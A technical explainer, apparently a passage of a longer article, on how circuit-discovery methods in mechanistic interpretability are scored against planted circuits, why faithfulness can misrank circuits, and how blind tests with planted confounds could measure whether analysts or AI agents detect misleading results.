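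Eighty edges picked at random would include 80 × 50/1,000 = 4 planted ones on average, so the analysis found ten times as many as expected by chance. Half of the returned edges are still wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 4.2%, because the network has 19 times as many unplanted edges as planted ones.

All three rates change with the number of edges returned. To compare methods without fixing that number, researchers rank all the edges, plot recall against the false-positive rate at every cut-off, and report the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random planted edge outranks a random other edge. For small circuits, the AUROC can be high even when the result is useless. If 50 of 1,000 edges are planted and a method ranks them just below 50 wrong edges, each planted edge outranks 900 of the 950 others. The AUROC is then about 0.95, but none of the top 50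 edges is correct. Precision at the intended circuit size is therefore worth reporting too.

### Nodes, edges and ties

An analysis can find all the right heads and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose the planted copying circuit has four edges: from the token embeddings to the early head P and to H, from P to H, and from H to the output. An analysis returns the same edges except that it connects P to the output instead of to H. Its precision and recall are both 100% for heads but only 75% for edges. The missed edge carries the information H uses to attend to the word it copies.

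The answer key can change when researchers convert nodes to edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, converted keys from InterpBench, the set of small networks trained to contain known circuits. Keeping only the edges listed in a key could drop contributions that the original node-based circuit preserves, so they kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. For one network, this raised the number of edges from 30 to 587. A method that returned only the 30 listed edges would have 100% recall against the short key and 5% against the long one.

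Comparisons between two circuits are just as sensitive. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in the proof language Lean. They extracted circuits from an ordinary network and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, then compared the ten most heavily used heads in each. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight of their ten heads would give.

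Most of that agreement came from how the code broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the code picked the lowest-numbered ones first, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the index fell to 0.028. Groups of similar edges overlapped by 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that accounted for the scores.

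Overlap between extracted circuits can be high by chance, so it needs a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same network, their edges overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. They also found that three ways of starting the final stage of training gave circuits of different sizes, and that the order of those sizes stayed the same across repeated extractions. But they note that reproducible sizes do not show that the extractions recovered the same components.

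They ask researchers to state which kind of circuit they report, the extraction rule and threshold, how they score components and break ties, the random baseline, and whether they compare heads or edges. For a planted circuit, researchers should fix these choices before seeing any scores. Otherwise they can easily pick the comparison that makes their preferred method look best.

### How MIB scores methods with and without a key

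*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares circuit-discovery methods on four ordinary language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and on one network with a planted circuit. The tasks for the ordinary models are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

Nobody knows the true circuits in those four models, so the benchmark uses faithfulness. For a circuit C in a network N,

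f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Each method supplies circuits C_k of several sizes, where k is the proportion of edges kept, from 0.1% upwards. Two scores then summarise the results:

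CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer, even if they favour it more strongly than the full network does. The circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full network, so 0 is best. A circuit with f = 1.3 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits, because sizes up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 10% and were perfect from 20% upwards would have a CMD of 0.15, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. The whole curve is more informative for anyone interested in small circuits.

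The benchmark's planted case is a network trained to carry out a known IOI circuit, and the reported score is the AUROC over its edges. The table gives some of the original scores. EAP-IG is EAP with integrated gradients.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
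| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP with patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 and the worst AUROC on the planted circuit, while EAP with mean replacement had a good AUROC but a poor CMD on GPT-2. The benchmark's designers suggest that exact patching did not always do best because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The scores show that a method's faithfulness on GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether it will find a planted circuit, but they come from different networks, so they do not show that either measure is wrong.

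The AUROC values are based on a single network. Random scores should average an AUROC of 0.5 but got 0.44, so small differences, such as 0.73 versus 0.71, mean little.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores from a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. One team averaged the edge scores from several existing methods. Its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team recalculated edge scores on resampled prompts and dropped the edges whose effect kept changing sign. Together with a better way of assembling the circuit, this gave a CMD for IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen. The same method did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45 and the older methods mostly scored between 0.09 and 0.16.

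The leading CMD scores for IOI are now so close to zero that they can hardly improve. None of the new methods has a published score on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they find the right edges more often. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests an attribution method on it, but notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than neurons.

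### Why published circuits make a weak answer key

For an ordinary language model, a researcher could use a circuit already worked out by hand as the answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with an AI research agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found problems with the answer keys.

They gave the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as patching, and wrote a description of the component's role. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles the human researchers had reported. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go.

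Some of the disagreements seemed to be the humans' fault. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent did not consistently see it attend to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for the IOI prompts that the earlier researchers studied. But scoring the agent against the label alone would penalise it for noticing that the behaviour is unreliable.

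The agent might also have already known the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed its heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of knowing the circuit too. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm much like the published one. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because it never mentioned recognising the IOI task, mostly used its own terminology, and still made mistakes.

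To test how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's descriptions became much less accurate when shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy changed little, which could mean either that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

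They then tried a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately the weights that determine what it writes, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups.

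The groups that human researchers proposed scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The human groups therefore reflect real similarities between heads, but fairly weak ones. On a circuit for completing acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the published one scored 0.16. The swap test checks only whether heads belong together, so it would give the same score even if every group had the wrong description.

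A planted circuit avoids the disputes about what the heads do, and a newly trained one cannot be in any model's training data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) benchmarks AI agents on explaining planted circuits in InterpBench networks. However, InterpBench is public, so future models could memorise its circuits too.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

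Without a reliable answer key, researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested whether this selects the better circuit. They compared only circuits of the same size, so that a circuit could not score higher by keeping more of the network.

They used four circuits that people had found by hand, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten planted circuits from InterpBench. Each circuit S got two scores:

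- **Faithfulness, F(S),** is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full network's on 100 validation prompts. The main version is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so higher is better.
- **Behaviour, Q(S),** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than it is instead how often the circuit names a later year.

Geng and colleagues calculated F in three ways, replacing activations outside the circuit with resampled activations, means or zeros. They always calculated Q with resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if Q is higher for one and F is higher for the other.

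The first experiment used circuits made by swapping some of the original circuit's edges or heads for others outside it. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four human-found tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Since no discovery method produced these circuits, the misrankings came from the evaluation alone.

For the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four circuit discovery methods 30 times on each task. The table shows how often faithfulness ranked two circuits from the same method in the wrong order on the human-found tasks. The figure in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher.

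| Method | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Without ties, a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of all pairs. Faithfulness under resampling is therefore informative, but faithfulness with zeros is often not much better than chance.

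The losses under resampling are small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one percentage point is about one prompt, so some of these rankings would probably change with a new set of prompts. Larger losses are less likely to be due to the choice of prompts. In the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling on the human-found tasks led to losses of at least five points, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 with zeros.

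Changing the faithfulness formula did not help. Under resampling, scores based on logit differences misranked 16.4% of the discovered pairs and scores based on probability differences misranked 17.6%, about as many as the KL divergence did. In 8.5% of comparisons across the three kinds of replacement, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct ranking.

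### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Suppose a circuit contains P and H, but H also uses a signal from another head indicating that the list is repeating. If that signal is replaced, H may attend to the wrong word. Another circuit might be less affected by the replaced signals and so get a higher faithfulness score, even though it describes the normal network less well.

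To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference in Q of at least half a point. They kept both circuits the same but restored some of the signals outside them to their normal values for each prompt. They restored these signals in groups, each consisting of all the replaced connections into one component. For each pair, they tried ten random sets of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. If a set corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, they checked whether it also did so on the test prompts.

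Restoring signals corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. The smallest sets were enough in 60 cases, and they typically restored the inputs to just one component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the rankings, because nothing else changed. But the figure of 96 overstates how specific the effect is, because each pair had up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking on both sets of prompts, about 95 of 100 pairs would be reversed anyway. Restoring 80% of the groups also brings both circuits close to the full network, where the difference between them may be tiny. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly. If it reversed those just as often, the search would show that rankings are fragile, but not that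 restoring normal signals makes them more accurate.

Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

### What the behavioural score misses

A high Q does not show that a circuit is the right one, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In their InterpBench results, many other circuits scored at least as high as the planted one. The circuits that EAP-IG found had an average Q at least as high as the planted circuit's in all ten tasks. In one task the planted circuit scored 97.8% and the EAP-IG circuits 100%. EAP-IG found at least 25 different circuits for each task, all the same size as the planted one, so at most one of them could have been identical to it.

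The published human-found circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the full network on only 34% of prompts. Three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did better on average.

Q also depends on a choice of replacement. Because it always uses resampling, it may be distorted in the same way, favouring circuits that work well with resampled signals. If Q had used zeros instead, some of the "better" circuits might have been the worse ones. This matters most for the high misranking rates under zeroing, where F uses zeros but Q uses resampling. Those rates show that the two conditions rank circuits differently, but not which condition is closer to the normal network. For InterpBench there is an independent reason to distrust zeroing, since zeroing spare components in some of its networks often changes the output.

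If the circuit is planted, researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the edges against the answer key. Natural models have no answer key, so a slightly higher faithfulness score is a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size.

### Planting a confound

Recovery scores measure whether an analysis finds a circuit, but not whether the analyst would notice if something else had produced the result. Researchers can measure that by planting confounds along with the circuit. Three kinds of confound are relevant to the claim that H copies the fourth word.

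| Planted confound | How to build it | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy component | Train a spare head to output the fourth word in a form that no later component uses | A probe finds the word in the head's output, so the head seems to do the copying |
| Correlated prompt features | Plant a head that copies whatever precedes the full stop, and supply prompts in which that is always the fourth word | Patching changes the answer as predicted, so the head seems to respond to the repetition |
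| Backup path | Plant H and a second head that copies the word only when H's signal is missing | Ablating H does little, so H seems not to copy |

The test then has seven steps.

1. Write down the claim and the result that would normally count as support for it.
2. Build some clean networks, in which that result would lead to the right conclusion, and some confounded ones, in which it would not.
3. Run the ordinary analysis on the confounded networks and check that it goes wrong. If it does not, there is no confound to detect. For a decoy, also patch and ablate it, alone and together with other spare components, to check that nothing uses its output.
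4. Remove accidental clues. If the confounded networks have a head trained to hold the fourth word, give each clean network a head trained in the same way to hold something irrelevant, such as the length of the first word. Match the networks on accuracy and on the size of their heads' outputs.
5. Label the networks with random codes, and have someone outside the analysis keep the key. The analysts should not know which networks are confounded, or how many.
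6. Let the analysts run whatever experiments they would run in a real study, including new prompts. Without new prompts, nobody could detect the full-stop confound, and the test would be unfair.
7. Before anyone opens the key, have the analysts record whether they think each result is confounded, and by what.

The last step matters because an analyst can flag a confounded network for the wrong reason. An analyst who blames the full stop when the problem is a decoy head has not detected the confound. Reporting each kind of confound separately also helps, since an overall rate of 75% could mean that the analysts caught every prompt confound but only half of the decoys.

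AI agents can serve as the analysts, which makes it practical to repeat the test on many networks. The networks should be new, for the reasons Haklay and colleagues found.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose analysts examine 20 confounded and 20 clean networks. They flag 15 of the confounded ones and 3 of the clean ones, so they detect 75% of the confounds and have a false-alarm rate of 15%. (These counts are invented.)

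The value of a flag in real research also depends on how many studies are confounded. If 10% are, then among 1,000 studies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Clean | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 210 flags, or about 36%, would be right. A flag would raise the chance of a confound from 10% to 36%, which is enough to justify running another control but not enough to reject the study. Without a flag, the chance would fall to about 3%. If half of all studies were confounded, 83% of flags would be right.

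Forty networks are also too few for precise rates. The 95% intervals are roughly 53% to 89% for the detection rate and 5% to 36% for the false-alarm rate. Even if the detection rate were exactly 75%, the share of flags that were correct could be anywhere from about 19% to 62%, depending on where the false-alarm rate fell in its interval. It is therefore worth adding clean networks. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 15% to within five percentage points would take about 200 of them.

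### Published tests with planted confounds

Very few published tests plant a confound and measure whether an analysis detects it. Blind tests of this kind on attention heads, neurons or circuits are rare, if any exist. The closest examples plant misleading features in data.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a method for finding which concepts an image-classifying network relies on, including shortcuts. Its simulation, ToyBrains, covers 90 networks. An auditor supplies a list of candidate concepts, including distractors that correlate with the concepts that matter. As the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, the error of every competing method rose because they failed to reject the distractors. ICON's error, measured as total variation distance (0 is a perfect match), stayed at or below about 0.3 in each of the last three layers. ICON also needed less data. Its error levelled off at about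 250 examples, while in one layer a standard regression measure needed about 5,000 to do as well.

This is similar to the test with correlated prompt features. But the distractors here are concepts in the auditor's list, not components of the network, and the "true" reliance on each concept is an estimate. This test measures how far a method's answer is from that estimate, so it does not give a rate of detected confounds or false alarms.

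Epidemiology has a more direct example. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, built a system called ARA, in which AI agents plan and write causal analyses of data such as health records. It works in four stages:

1. One agent proposes a study plan, and another challenges its assumptions until it has no objections left.
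2. Other agents generate artificial data with a known effect. One dataset satisfies the plan's assumptions, and up to three more each violate an assumption on purpose.
3. An agent that cannot see the true effects writes the analysis code.
4. The system runs the code on the artificial data and checks whether it recovers the effect and reports the violations. If the code fails, another agent repairs it, for up to 12 rounds.

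Girshovitz and colleagues compared ARA with a single request to Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 real studies, each with a precise and a vague version of the question. Neither method was clearly more accurate. ARA's average error on precise questions was 30%, compared with 39% for the single request, but ARA did worse on vague questions. ARA also failed more often to give a confidence interval (on 11 precise questions compared with 7, and on 13 vague questions compared with 5). Some of these failures were crashes. In others, ARA withheld a causal estimate because the data lacked something the plan required, such as a necessary covariate.

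ARA has most of the parts of a planted-confound test, but it uses the violations to improve the code and does not report what share of them the code detected. The 33 real studies cannot supply that rate because they contain no planted violations, and Girshovitz and colleagues warn that experts need to check the concerns ARA raises about them. Passing the artificial tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the code can be repaired several times against the same datasets and may end up catching only the violations in them. Those datasets also leave out any violation the planning agent did not think of. Keeping some violations back until the code is final, and having someone else choose them, would give the missing detection rate.

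The audit by Khanzadeh and colleagues comes closest among tests on networks. It measured how often random interventions exposed the invalid guarantees caused by a known fault, but only for an automated procedure and one kind of fault.

InterpBench could supply most of what a larger test needs. Its training already penalises spare heads that affect the answer. An added term that rewards one spare head for encoding the fourth word would produce a decoy, and rewarding that head for encoding something irrelevant instead would produce the matching clean network.
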